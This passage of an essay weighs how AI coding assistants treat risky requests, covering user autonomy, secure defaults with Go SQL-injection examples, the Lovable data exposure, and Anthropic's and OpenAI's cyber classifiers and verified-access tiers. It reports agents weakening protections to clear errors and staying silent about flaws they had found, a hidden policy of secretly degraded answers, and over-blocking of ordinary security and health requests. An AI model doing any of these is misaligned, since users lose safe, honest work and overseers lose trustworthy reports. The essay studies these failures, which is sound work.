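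The Spec also limits users, who can explicitly override its user-level principles but not its root-level rules. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's explanation of the root level now puts more emphasis on exposing private personal information and breaking the law. A receptionist who told the assistant to leave patients' records open might therefore run into a rule that no user can waive. The Spec considers people who never use the assistant as well. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant professional norms.

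It is harder to tell how GPT should apply all this to the keystroke recorder, which is a difficult case because the manager may or may not have told the staff. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

### Why the user should decide

The argument from user autonomy rests partly on users knowing more about their own situation. Unlike a reviewer at an AI company, the receptionist knows whether the form will hold real patient histories or is only a mock-up for a meeting, how the clinic collects the information today, and what the clinic can afford.

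Another reason to write the code is that people have a right to run their own affairs, even badly. If someone chooses a legal but very dangerous activity, or a risky personal venture, Askell and colleagues want Claude to express concern and respect the decision. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) described the assistant as fundamentally a tool for empowering people, and aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible.

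Scale makes the argument stronger, because an engineer who overrules a client affects one project, while an assistant that overruled its users would apply one company's idea of acceptable risk to an enormous amount of software. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can access, understand and help shape, not AI whose benefits or control belong to a few. A review queue run by the provider would also be a form of central control, and it would probably be hardest on small organisations without their own security teams.

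### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI also trains models to handle dual-use requests with a method it calls safe completions. Under the older approach, a model judged the user's intent from the request and then either complied or refused. This works poorly when a security tester and a thief would use the same words, because the model has to either help both or refuse both.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the replacement, which has two stages. The model first learns from examples to reason about OpenAI's written safety policies. It then goes through reinforcement learning, which scores each of its answers. An unsafe answer loses points in proportion to how severe the problem is, while a helpful one gains points, whether it does what the user asked or helps indirectly. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can, which can be a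 partial answer that nobody could act on directly or a suggestion of something safer.

OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it had trained this way, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use prompts and substantially more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. The models differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method, but OpenAI also reports gains in controlled experiments.

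*ALTSTEER* (2026) offers a more conservative alternative, which keeps the refusal but makes it more useful by adding an explanation and constructive suggestions. A manager who asked for a hidden recorder would still be refused, but the assistant might suggest monitoring that the staff know about.

Judging the answer probably helps less with programs than with explanations. A general explanation of how password theft works can inform a defender without equipping a thief. But a keystroke recorder has to be complete to be useful, and the complete program may be the same whether or not the manager is honest. The assistant can still decide whether to include some features that make abuse easier, such as hiding the recorder from the person at the keyboard.

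Accidental risk is easier to spot in the answer than in the request. The receptionist's request looks harmless, and the danger appears only in code that lacks an access check. But the gains OpenAI reports are for dual-use prompts, so they aren't evidence that a model trained this way would write a more secure form.

### What the assistant would do with the two requests

For the clinic's form, the assistant would first explain, in words the receptionist can follow, that anyone who finds the web address might be able to read the patients' histories. It would propose separate accounts for staff, a way for each patient to see only their own answers, and a check on the server every time someone opens a record. It would mention that an existing product for clinics might be a better choice. Then it would build the safer version and fill it with invented patient records.

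The clinic can throw away a draft of the form, but it can't undo a leak once the form is published. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if the user asks for them. An assistant that followed this guidance would at least stop before putting real histories online without protection.

Suppose the receptionist replies that logins annoy elderly patients and asks the assistant to remove them. Under the strictest version of the second position, the assistant would object once more and then remove them, but the contractor in Claude's constitution would not. Sending each patient a single-use link might satisfy both, and a good engineer would suggest something like it before arguing about who decides.

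For the keystroke recorder, the assistant would point out that the log will contain passwords and private messages, and mention any legal duties, such as the UK requirements to assess the risks and tell staff. It might suggest something less intrusive, such as recording which programs people use. If the manager still wanted keystrokes, the assistant would write a recorder that displays a notice, skips password fields and deletes old logs.

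The assistant wouldn't demand proof that the staff know. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude typically can't verify what people say about themselves, but think even an unverified reason can make it more or less likely that a request is innocent. A stated purpose can also rule out help. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says they want to kill their sister with it. Likewise, the assistant should refuse a manager who says the recorder is for reading an employee's messages to a lover.

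None of this would stop a patient liar. The manager could accept the version with the notice and have someone delete the notice later.

### Does advice change what people build?

Experiments with human programmers suggest that advice can work well when it arrives at the right moment. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski and colleagues (2018) built warnings into a cryptography library, a set of ready-made functions for tasks such as encryption. When a programmer made an insecure choice, such as an outdated algorithm, the library displayed an explanation of the problem and hints for a secure solution. In a controlled online experiment with 53 participants, 73% of those who received the advice fixed their insecure code.

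People may not think about security unless prompted. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students a programming task that involved storing users' passwords. They told half the students to store the passwords securely, and none of the other students did so.

When the researchers asked why, the students often said they would have been more careful if they had been working for a company. Naiakshina and colleagues therefore hired 43 freelance developers for a similar task in a 2019 study, *"If you want, I can store the encrypted password"*. The freelancers didn't store passwords securely either unless someone prompted them. Some also had misconceptions about secure storage or used outdated methods, so an instruction to be secure is not always enough.

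Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, tried nudges, which steer people towards a better choice without removing the others. They used Stack Overflow, a website that programmers often copy code from. A neural network judged whether the site's code examples used cryptography securely, and the system pointed programmers towards secure ones. For 99.37% of the insecure examples, the site already had a similar, secure alternative. In a user study, the nudges significantly improved participants' results on common cryptographic tasks for Android phones.

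In the experiments by Gorski and by Fischer, the advice came with something the programmer could use straight away. This supports one part of the good engineer's job, proposing a safer version. The results are less relevant to the receptionist, because the participants could program and could understand a warning about an encryption algorithm well enough to act on it. Warnings may also lose their effect once people have seen too many.

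An AI assistant both gives the advice and writes the code, so it can act on its own warning. Some agents in Deng and colleagues' reruns didn't. They stated the concern and did the work, as the second position requires, but they didn't write the safer version. Naiakshina's students needed someone to tell them to store passwords securely, which suggests that an assistant should give itself that instruction every time, as it is able to do.

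### Users who cannot judge the advice

Critics of this position object that users can't make an informed decision if they can't judge the advice. A receptionist who reads that the form "lacks server-side authorisation" may click "continue" without understanding the risk. Critics also argue that autonomy gives people authority only over their own affairs, so it doesn't entitle the receptionist to accept a risk to patients' medical histories when the patients would bear the harm and had no say.

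Defenders can answer the first half of this objection quite well. The receptionist doesn't need to understand authorisation to understand that strangers could read the histories. The assistant can also make the safer version the default, so a user who ignores or misunderstands the advice still gets a protected form. The user then needs to make an informed decision only about removing the protection.

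The second half is harder to answer. Defenders can point out that a reviewer wouldn't ask the patients either. They can also have the assistant ask the receptionist to show the warning to the doctor who runs the clinic, which would be a light form of escalation that needs no queue at the AI company. But the doctor may understand security no better than the receptionist, and still couldn't consent for the patients. The contractor's version of the position is therefore easier to defend, because it lets users decide what affects themselves but has the assistant refuse to remove basic protections for other people.

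A manager may understand that the log will capture private messages and want it for that reason. Better explanations don't help when the person being advised gains from ignoring the advice. The staff then depend on the law or on the assistant's willingness to refuse.

Even a receptionist who follows every piece of advice remains exposed to flaws that the assistant never notices and so can't warn about.

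## The case for secure defaults over judging the request

Supporters of the third position start from the flaws that nobody notices. They would change the tools so that the dangerous version of a program is hard to write and the safe version takes no special knowledge, which would remove the need to ask what the receptionist intends.

Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, argues in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) that responsibility for safety should move from the developer to programming languages, libraries and the systems that build and run software. Kern explains why in *Safe Coding* (2025). Many serious flaws come from "risky operations", which are safe only if some condition holds when they run. That condition may depend on code in a distant part of the program, and Kern considers it unrealistic to expect developers to ensure it holds every time.

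The remedy is to wrap each risky operation in a small module that guarantees the condition itself. Experts check the module carefully, and everyone else builds on it. This argument doesn't depend on the developer being human, so it should apply equally to an AI that forgets a rule.

### A query that does not compile

Suppose the clinic's form has a search box where staff type a patient's surname. The program turns the surname into a query in SQL, the language that most databases use. An unsafe version, in the programming language Go, glues the surname into the query:

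```go
query := "SELECT history FROM patients WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
rows, err := db.Query(query)
```

This works for "Jones". But if someone types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the database receives a query for every patient whose surname is x or for whom a equals a. The second condition is always true, so the database returns every history in the clinic. This attack is called SQL injection.

The safe version sends the surname separately and puts a question mark where it belongs:

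```go
rows, err := db.Query("SELECT history FROM patients WHERE surname = ?", surname)
```

The database now treats any input as a surname, so an attacker's input only triggers a search for a patient with that surname. Security guides widely recommend this approach, but an ordinary library accepts both the safe and unsafe versions because it handles every query as text.

Kern's solution is a library that no longer accepts ordinary text. It accepts only a special type, `TrustedSqlString`, and the only way to make one is from text that a programmer wrote into the source code:

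```go
// Compiles: the whole query is fixed in the source code
query := trustedsql.New("SELECT history FROM patients WHERE surname = ?")
rows, err := safeDB.Query(query, surname)

// Does not compile: the surname comes from outside
query := trustedsql.New("SELECT history FROM patients WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'")
```

A compiler translates source code into a program that can run. It rejects the last line because the types don't match, so the unsafe search box never becomes a working program. Whoever wrote the line gets an error message, which can point to the safe alternative.

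The old, unsafe function is still there underneath, so Kern adds an automatic check that blocks direct use of it except in modules on a list that security experts control. A developer who needs the risky operation has to ask those experts first. Kern's system therefore includes human review, but the experts see only a few unusual pieces of code and never need to see the request that prompted it.

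The same idea protects web pages. A patient could type a small program into the box for allergies, and an unprotected page would run it in the receptionist's browser when the receptionist opened the answer. This attack is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. Trusted Types is a browser feature that guards against it. Once a site turns it on, the browser rejects plain text wherever text could run as code and accepts only values that came through the site's approved functions. The browser checks this when the page runs, not when the code is compiled, so a mistake shows up as a broken page. Deng and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a reply from an outside service into a page without making it safe. Trusted Types would probably have turned that hidden flaw into a visible error.

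### The record at Google

Google has used these methods for more than a decade. According to Kern, hundreds of its complex web applications together now average less than one XSS report a year, and Google Photos, which has used the hardened frameworks from the start, has never had one. In more than ten years, nobody has reported an SQL injection flaw in any of the hundreds of applications that use the safe database libraries.

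These are Google's own figures, and they count only reported flaws, so the true number may be higher. Kern also gives no comparison group. But Google pays outsiders who find such flaws, so many people have had a reason to look for them.

There are more detailed numbers for Android, Google's phone operating system. Its problem was memory safety. Programs in the older languages C and C++ can read or overwrite memory they shouldn't touch, which attackers can use to take over a device. Languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most of these errors. Around 2019 the Android team began to favour them for new code and left most of the old code as it was.

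Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that their share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 a few years later (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share didn't shrink just because other kinds of flaw became more common.

Vander Stoep also reports that Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, with one known memory-safety flaw, which the team fixed before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with a historical rate of roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The comparison is somewhat unfair because people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code, and an estimate based on a single flaw is unreliable. Still, the gap is so large that Rust's rate would be lower even after a big correction.

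Safer tools may not slow people down, which is the usual objection to them. On Android, Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and the team withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size from overlapping groups of engineers, though the two languages may still have been used for different tasks.

Even strict defaults have exceptions. About 4% of Android's Rust code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can use riskier operations, and the near miss came from a flaw in one of these blocks. Google also had a separate protection in Android's memory system that would have stopped anyone from exploiting the flaw.

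Not all of this applies to the clinic. Applications like the receptionist's are mostly written in JavaScript and TypeScript, which are already memory-safe, so the clinic already has the benefit seen on Android. Safe queries and safe markup would help more. In Deng and colleagues' audit, injection flaws, including XSS, affected 54% of the applications. But they made up only 17% of all the flaws, while broken access control made up 29%. Safe queries don't prevent broken access control, because a correctly built query can still fetch a record that the user has no right to see.

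### Missing access rules on Lovable

The best-known bad default in an AI app builder concerned access control. Applications built with Lovable ran largely in the visitor's browser and fetched their data directly from a database hosted by another company, Supabase. The browser's key to the database was public by design, so all the protection had to come from row-level security, a set of database rules that determine which rows each visitor can read or change. If nobody wrote the rules, anyone could read the whole table.

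In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes finding a security weakness on 20 March 2025 in Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. Changing one request returned the entire table of users, with about 500 email addresses. The next day, Palmer and a colleague ran a script over 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. It found 303 badly protected access points in 170 of the projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services. The script checked only home pages, so the true share was probably higher. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, but an engineer at another company independently found the same weakness and demonstrated it publicly in April.

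Lovable released a security scanner on 24 April. Palmer objected that it checked only whether a table had a rule, not whether the rule was right. A month later, Linkable seemed to have a rule, but Palmer's team got past it by removing the login details from a request. They could even add a record marked as paid.

Palmer published the flaw on 29 May under the catalogue number CVE-2025-48757. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data, according to *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. That might be reasonable for a professional who chose the database and knows what row-level security is. But it is hard to see how the receptionist could accept responsibility for a setting that the tool never mentioned, and supporters of secure defaults would say that only the toolmaker was in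 a position to get it right.

### What the app builders have changed

Supabase has since changed its own defaults. In a review of its 2025 security work, it reports that row-level security is now on by default for any table created in its dashboard. A second change probably matters more for assistants, which would more often create tables by running SQL commands. In April, Supabase (2026) announced that new tables would no longer be reachable from the internet through its automatic interface unless someone explicitly grants access. This began to take effect as the default for new projects on 30 May 2026, and existing projects are due to follow on 30 October.

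Forgetting a step under the new default gives the receptionist a form that doesn't work, which somebody will notice, instead of exposing the patients' histories as it did under the old default.

Lovable has mostly changed what happens when users publish an app. Since June 2026, it has automatically run a 10-to-15-second check for problems such as missing access rules before an app goes online, according to *How Lovable protects your apps automatically* (Lovable, 2026). Lovable can also fix simpler problems automatically, but users have to switch this on. Its rival Replit introduced a similar check in September 2025, which users can turn off (Replit, 2025).

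Only part of this is a secure default in the strict sense. According to Lovable's documentation, a user with unresolved critical findings can usually publish anyway. Administrators can block this, but the block is on by default only in new workspaces for Enterprise customers, who are the most likely to have a security team. The receptionist gets a warning but can ignore it. Lovable still tells users that they are responsible for their app's security.

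A secure default also works only if the assistant leaves it in place. If the form fails because the table is closed, the quickest repair is to open the table to everyone. In an article from the security company Aikido, Lovable's own security chief warns that AI will remove a constraint to get code running unless someone tells it not to. Some agents in Deng and colleagues' audit removed constraints for this reason. Kern's method addresses this by keeping the list of permitted exceptions out of the developer's hands. An app builder that supplies the template, the database connection and the hosting could similarly refuse to publish any patient table that is open to the public. A general assistant that works in any folder on any computer has much less control over what it builds on.

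### Do assistants follow secure examples and rules?

If assistants tend to imitate the code around them, a secure starting template would act as a default for the code they write later. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. In one experiment, agents wrote the server side of 96 web applications, each in a folder next to finished applications that they didn't need for the task. The researchers changed only whether those neighbouring applications were secure. The share of the agents' applications that worked and passed the security tests was 4.4 percentage points higher on average with secure neighbours than with none, and 3.4 points lower with insecure neighbours than with none.

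The effect was much larger when the agents had to understand the existing code to do the job. In a second experiment, they filled in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project in which similar code either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. When the similar code lacked the check, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

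Instructions changed how strongly the agents imitated existing code. Telling them to follow the project's existing style widened the gap between results with good and bad surrounding code. Warning them not to copy bugs narrowed the gap, but in the web applications it also reduced the benefit of good examples. The warning apparently made the agents rely less on all existing code, whether safe or unsafe.

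This is encouraging for a company that controls its templates, though the clinic's case is closer to the web applications, where the result was modest. It also means that a clinic that asks for a new page in an old, insecure application may get another insecure page, probably without a warning. When their C and C++ solutions were flawed, Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in its closing message 11.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, although both usually found it when the researchers asked them to check for bugs.

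Rule files are the other way to give an assistant defaults. These are text files of standing instructions that it reads whenever it works on a project. The ready-made security instructions that Deng and colleagues tried in their reruns work in much the same way, but they helped with some kinds of flaw more than others:

| Kind of flaw | Returned without the instructions | Returned with them |
|---|---|---|
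| A protection the user never mentioned | 24.2% | 9.1% |
| A protection applied in only part of the application | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| A protection weakened to clear an error | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| A security task put off and then forgotten | 28.6% | 28.6% |

Each figure comes from 21 to 66 runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The first row matters most for the receptionist, because unmentioned protections were the largest group in the audit. The third row is a problem for the whole position, because a default is weak if an agent overrides it in a quarter of such cases.

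Few projects have written security rules for their coding assistants. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a survey that found security content in 14.8% of 2,303 instruction files. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) classified instructions in files for the coding tool Cursor and found that about 4.4% concerned security. Some files made security worse, for example by including secret keys. OWASP warns that anyone who can edit a rule file can silently influence all the code generated afterwards, and recommends reviewing changes to these files as strictly as changes to the system that releases the software.

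A written rule also depends on the model following it. A permission setting that denies access to a file, or a database that rejects a query, works whether or not the model follows the rule. Kern's results come from this stronger kind of default, so they don't show that a rule file would work as well.

### What EU law will require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, makes secure defaults a legal duty for many hardware and software products supplied commercially in the EU. Manufacturers must deliver these products with a secure default configuration and let users reset them to it. A manufacturer and a business customer may agree otherwise only for a product made to that customer's order. Automatic security updates, where applicable, must also be on by default, with a clear way to opt out.

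The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Under the text adopted that year, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and the rules on default configuration apply from 11 December 2027.

The Act probably won't apply to the receptionist's form, because a clinic that builds software for its own use isn't supplying a product. The Act also generally excludes pure web services unless a product depends on them to work. It would apply to a company that sold a keystroke recorder, but probably not to a manager who had an assistant build one for the office.

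The Act also requires manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and use the result when they plan and design it, so defaults don't replace judging risk. On this point, EU law is closer to the first position than to the third.

### What remains for the two requests

Suppose an app builder adopted every default described above. The clinic's form would be much safer, and the keystroke recorder only slightly.

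| What could go wrong | What a default can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinic's form** | | |
| An attacker types SQL into the search box | The safe library rejects a query built that way | Very little |
| A patient's answer runs as code in the receptionist's browser | Trusted Types blocks it | Very little, if the approved functions are sound |
| Strangers read the patient table | The table starts closed | Someone, or the assistant, may open it too widely |
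| Every employee can read every history | Start with no access for anyone | Someone must decide who needs which records |
| The clinic collects more than it needs or keeps it too long | Set a deletion date in the template | Whether the clinic may lawfully collect the data at all |
| **Keystroke recorder** | | |
| A stranger finds the log | Encrypt it and restrict access | The manager can still read it |
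| The staff don't know about it | Display a notice | The manager can have the notice removed |
| The manager wants to read private messages | Nothing | All of the risk |

As the row about employees shows, secure defaults don't always remove the need to ask what the user intends. They do for injection, because hardly any legitimate program needs to let a stranger rewrite its queries, so one rule fits them all. But the correct access rule depends on how the clinic works, and a default that lets nobody open a table is safe but useless. Perhaps only the treating doctor should see a full history, while the receptionist sees the appointment and any allergies. No library can supply that rule in advance, so the assistant has to ask or guess.

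An automatic check can also miss a wrong rule because it looks just like a right one, as the second visit to Linkable showed. According to Lovable's documentation, its more thorough check reads all of an app's code and looks for mistakes in who can do what. Even that check needs some information about what the clinic wanted.

Secure defaults are even less able to prevent unlawful data collection. A database can pass every technical test and securely store medical histories that the clinic had no legal right to collect. A template could prompt the receptionist to give a reason for each question on the form, but that would bring back the questions about purpose that secure defaults were meant to avoid.

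Kern openly states the limit that applies to the recorder: safe coding is for well-meaning developers who make mistakes, and it offers no assurance against malicious ones. A determined programmer could get around `TrustedSqlString` by rebuilding hostile text one character at a time from approved letters. Kern reports that this hasn't been a significant problem at Google, because trusted developers are very unlikely to write something so obviously wrong.

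The manager doesn't need any such trick, because recording keystrokes is what the program is for. Operating system defaults can create an obstacle. Apple's macOS, for example, requires permission before a program can read what someone types in other programs. That protects a person who controls their own laptop, but an employer who sets up the laptop can grant the permission before handing it over.

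## The case for blocking a narrow class and verifying who asks

Secure defaults don't stop people who want a harmful program, so providers need another way to stop them. For cybersecurity, Anthropic and OpenAI both leave most software requests unrestricted. But before the model answers, they check for a small class of work that could do severe damage. Professionals who do such work can apply for fewer restrictions.

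This is an automatic form of request-time assessment. Human reviewers mostly examine the people who apply for access and don't read each request.

The case for blocking rests on how much damage this small class of software could do. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do, not what an ordinary user can get from them. Supporters of blocking would say this difference is the reason to have safeguards.

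The case for checking identity is that a provider often can't tell from a request what the user intends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who wants to fix the flaws or an attacker who wants to exploit them. Verification lets the provider distinguish some of these users before they ask.

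### Anthropic's four categories

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations that secure important software, through Project Glasswing. It began adding about 150 more in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but with stricter safeguards.

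The main safeguard is a set of safety classifiers. Anthropic trains those for cybersecurity to distinguish four categories of use:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power supplies or medical devices | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, getting past a login | Block it unless Anthropic has a good way to limit it to trusted users |
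| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing security updates, studying logs | Allow it |

The top two categories, prohibited and high-risk, differ in who benefits. Anthropic prohibits work that helps attackers much more than defenders, though it admits that defenders regularly do some of it, such as testing whether a program can hide from antivirus software. Security professionals routinely do high-risk work. A penetration tester does the same things as an attacker, and they differ in who they are and whether the system's owner agreed.

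Anthropic blocks many of the uses in the third row even though it doesn't find them very worrying. It calls this a safety margin. Classifiers make mistakes near the boundary, so Anthropic moves the boundary outwards until a request has to look clearly safe to get through. This catches more attacks but also produces more false positives. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

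One of the boundaries also depends on what competitors release. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, because defenders gain more from that than attackers do, but it tries to block the model from finding very complex ones that normally take a top expert to discover. As rival models improve, the same request could move from the second row to the third.

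### What happens to a flagged request

The classifiers check each request to Fable separately from the model. If they detect one of the restricted subjects, Fable doesn't answer. At launch, the request went instead to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal. It reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback to Opus.

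The user may still not get what they asked for, because Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards. To measure the classifiers alone, Anthropic replaced the fallback with a plain block and ran hacking tests, on which Fable made no progress. Nobody in those tests tried to bypass the safeguards, so the results show that the classifiers detect openly offensive work, but not how well they would work against a determined attacker.

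Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, keeps this design but blocks less often. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before.

Flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, but flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Fable has improved since June while the cybersecurity fallback has stayed the same, so a developer whose harmless request is flagged probably gets a bigger drop in capability than before, even if false flags are less frequent.

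### How professionals get fewer restrictions

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had offered a single level of access. The combined programme has three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Also authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks and exploits | Also authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids and bank transfers |
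| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the proof applicants must provide. An individual needs government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two testers with security certificates. It must also have public information about its services and recent evidence of its work, such as a client reference.

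Applicants must also protect their accounts. Red Team Access requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls, presumably because a stolen login would give the thief the same freedom as the tester. Even the highest tier doesn't permit extortion, physical damage or any request with a stated malicious purpose.

The tiers made a measurable difference when Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges that involve planning and carrying out an attack in several stages. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Anthropic doesn't intend that tier for simulated attacks, so the 46 blocks are mostly a good result, but the four successes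 suggest that the safeguards still don't fully separate defence from attack.

Some defenders can benefit from the strongest model without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model towards harm, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a finished result. Anthropic's Claude Security product therefore uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Customers on Claude's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security without joining the verification programme.

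### OpenAI's version

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it as part of Daybreak, its range of security products. It has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents, and Daybreak Red adds advanced, authorised security assessments. Red also gives access to the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber, but the newer GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval.

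After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak, and in the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, each user then has to switch it on. Until these steps are done, verified professionals get the standard refusals. Anthropic's programme, by contrast, turns on automatically for individuals and small teams.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's schemes diverged further with GPT-6.2. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol require Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for. An independent researcher who passes OpenAI's identity check therefore gets fewer refusals only on older models. Anthropic offers the same researcher Claude Mythos 5.2 under Defense Access. Neither company has published evidence showing whose judgement is better.

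OpenAI also limits accounts. Many companies build its models into their own products through its API, an interface that lets one program use another. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that automated systems look for suspicious activity on API models that OpenAI rates "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI can temporarily cut off access to the model if they find too much. If a company gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, one user's behaviour could cause the whole company to lose access.

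OpenAI says Codex and the API have different safeguards. The Codex fallback mentioned earlier still gives the user an answer. With the API, the program that made the request receives an error code. An assistant built on the API would need instructions for handling that error, or its user might see only that the work had stopped.

### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5's launch also showed what happens when a provider restricts a model without telling the user. The model's 319-page system card, a document about its capabilities and safety, disclosed a limit on help with frontier AI development, including writing software for training large models and designing AI chips.

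For these requests, Fable kept answering, but less well, instead of falling back to Opus. The possible methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model itself, according to the system card quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026). The user would see no notice. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic argued that a written rule mostly restrains people who follow rules, so enforcing it with a technical limit would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

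Anthropic later explained that it had hidden the limit because users can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. It believed it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release Fable quickly with very few false positives. This is a real advantage, because people whose requests were never flagged would have lost nothing directly.

The critics reply that they could no longer tell the cause of any bad advice from Claude. Ready had trained an AI component that reorders search results for a small travel app, and argued that AI laboratories are no longer the only ones doing such work. If Claude gave bad advice about the component, Ready could not know whether the cause was a model error, an impossible problem or a hidden policy. A developer who sees a refusal can use another tool, but one who receives a deliberately weakened answer may spend days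 looking for a mistake of their own, or build the bad advice into a product.

This makes 0.03% a poor measure of the harm. The hidden limit would have weakened very few answers, but it gave every developer working with AI components a reason to doubt the answers they received. The limit is also hard to reconcile with the rule in Claude's constitution against secretly delivering watered-down work.

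*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should be able to see which safeguards apply and why. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API developers would receive a reason for the refusal. The company warned that false positives might increase while it refined the classifiers.

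Making the limit visible answered only part of the criticism. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complaining that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Both objections also apply to a visible limit. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

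### Does the class stay narrow?

The blocked class is a small share of all sessions but a large share of security work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". In June, the head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team complained that Fable rejected anything remotely related to cybersecurity, even a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*.

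Biology followed a similar course. Anthropic first sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, then cut the number of biology requests it sent there by about 85% in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says users' questions about symptoms or laboratory results should be rerouted far less often. So the original class included many everyday health questions.

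Blocking too much at first and narrowing later is defensible if a single missed case could be catastrophic. But the provider decides which subjects to restrict, and it can add new ones even while narrowing the restriction on each. Fable's list also covers distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), and since June it has openly included frontier AI development. Anthropic gives safety reasons for restricting distillation, but both restrictions also protect it from competitors. The risk of attacks on power grids does much less to justify a rule against helping a rival train a model.

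### Who is left out

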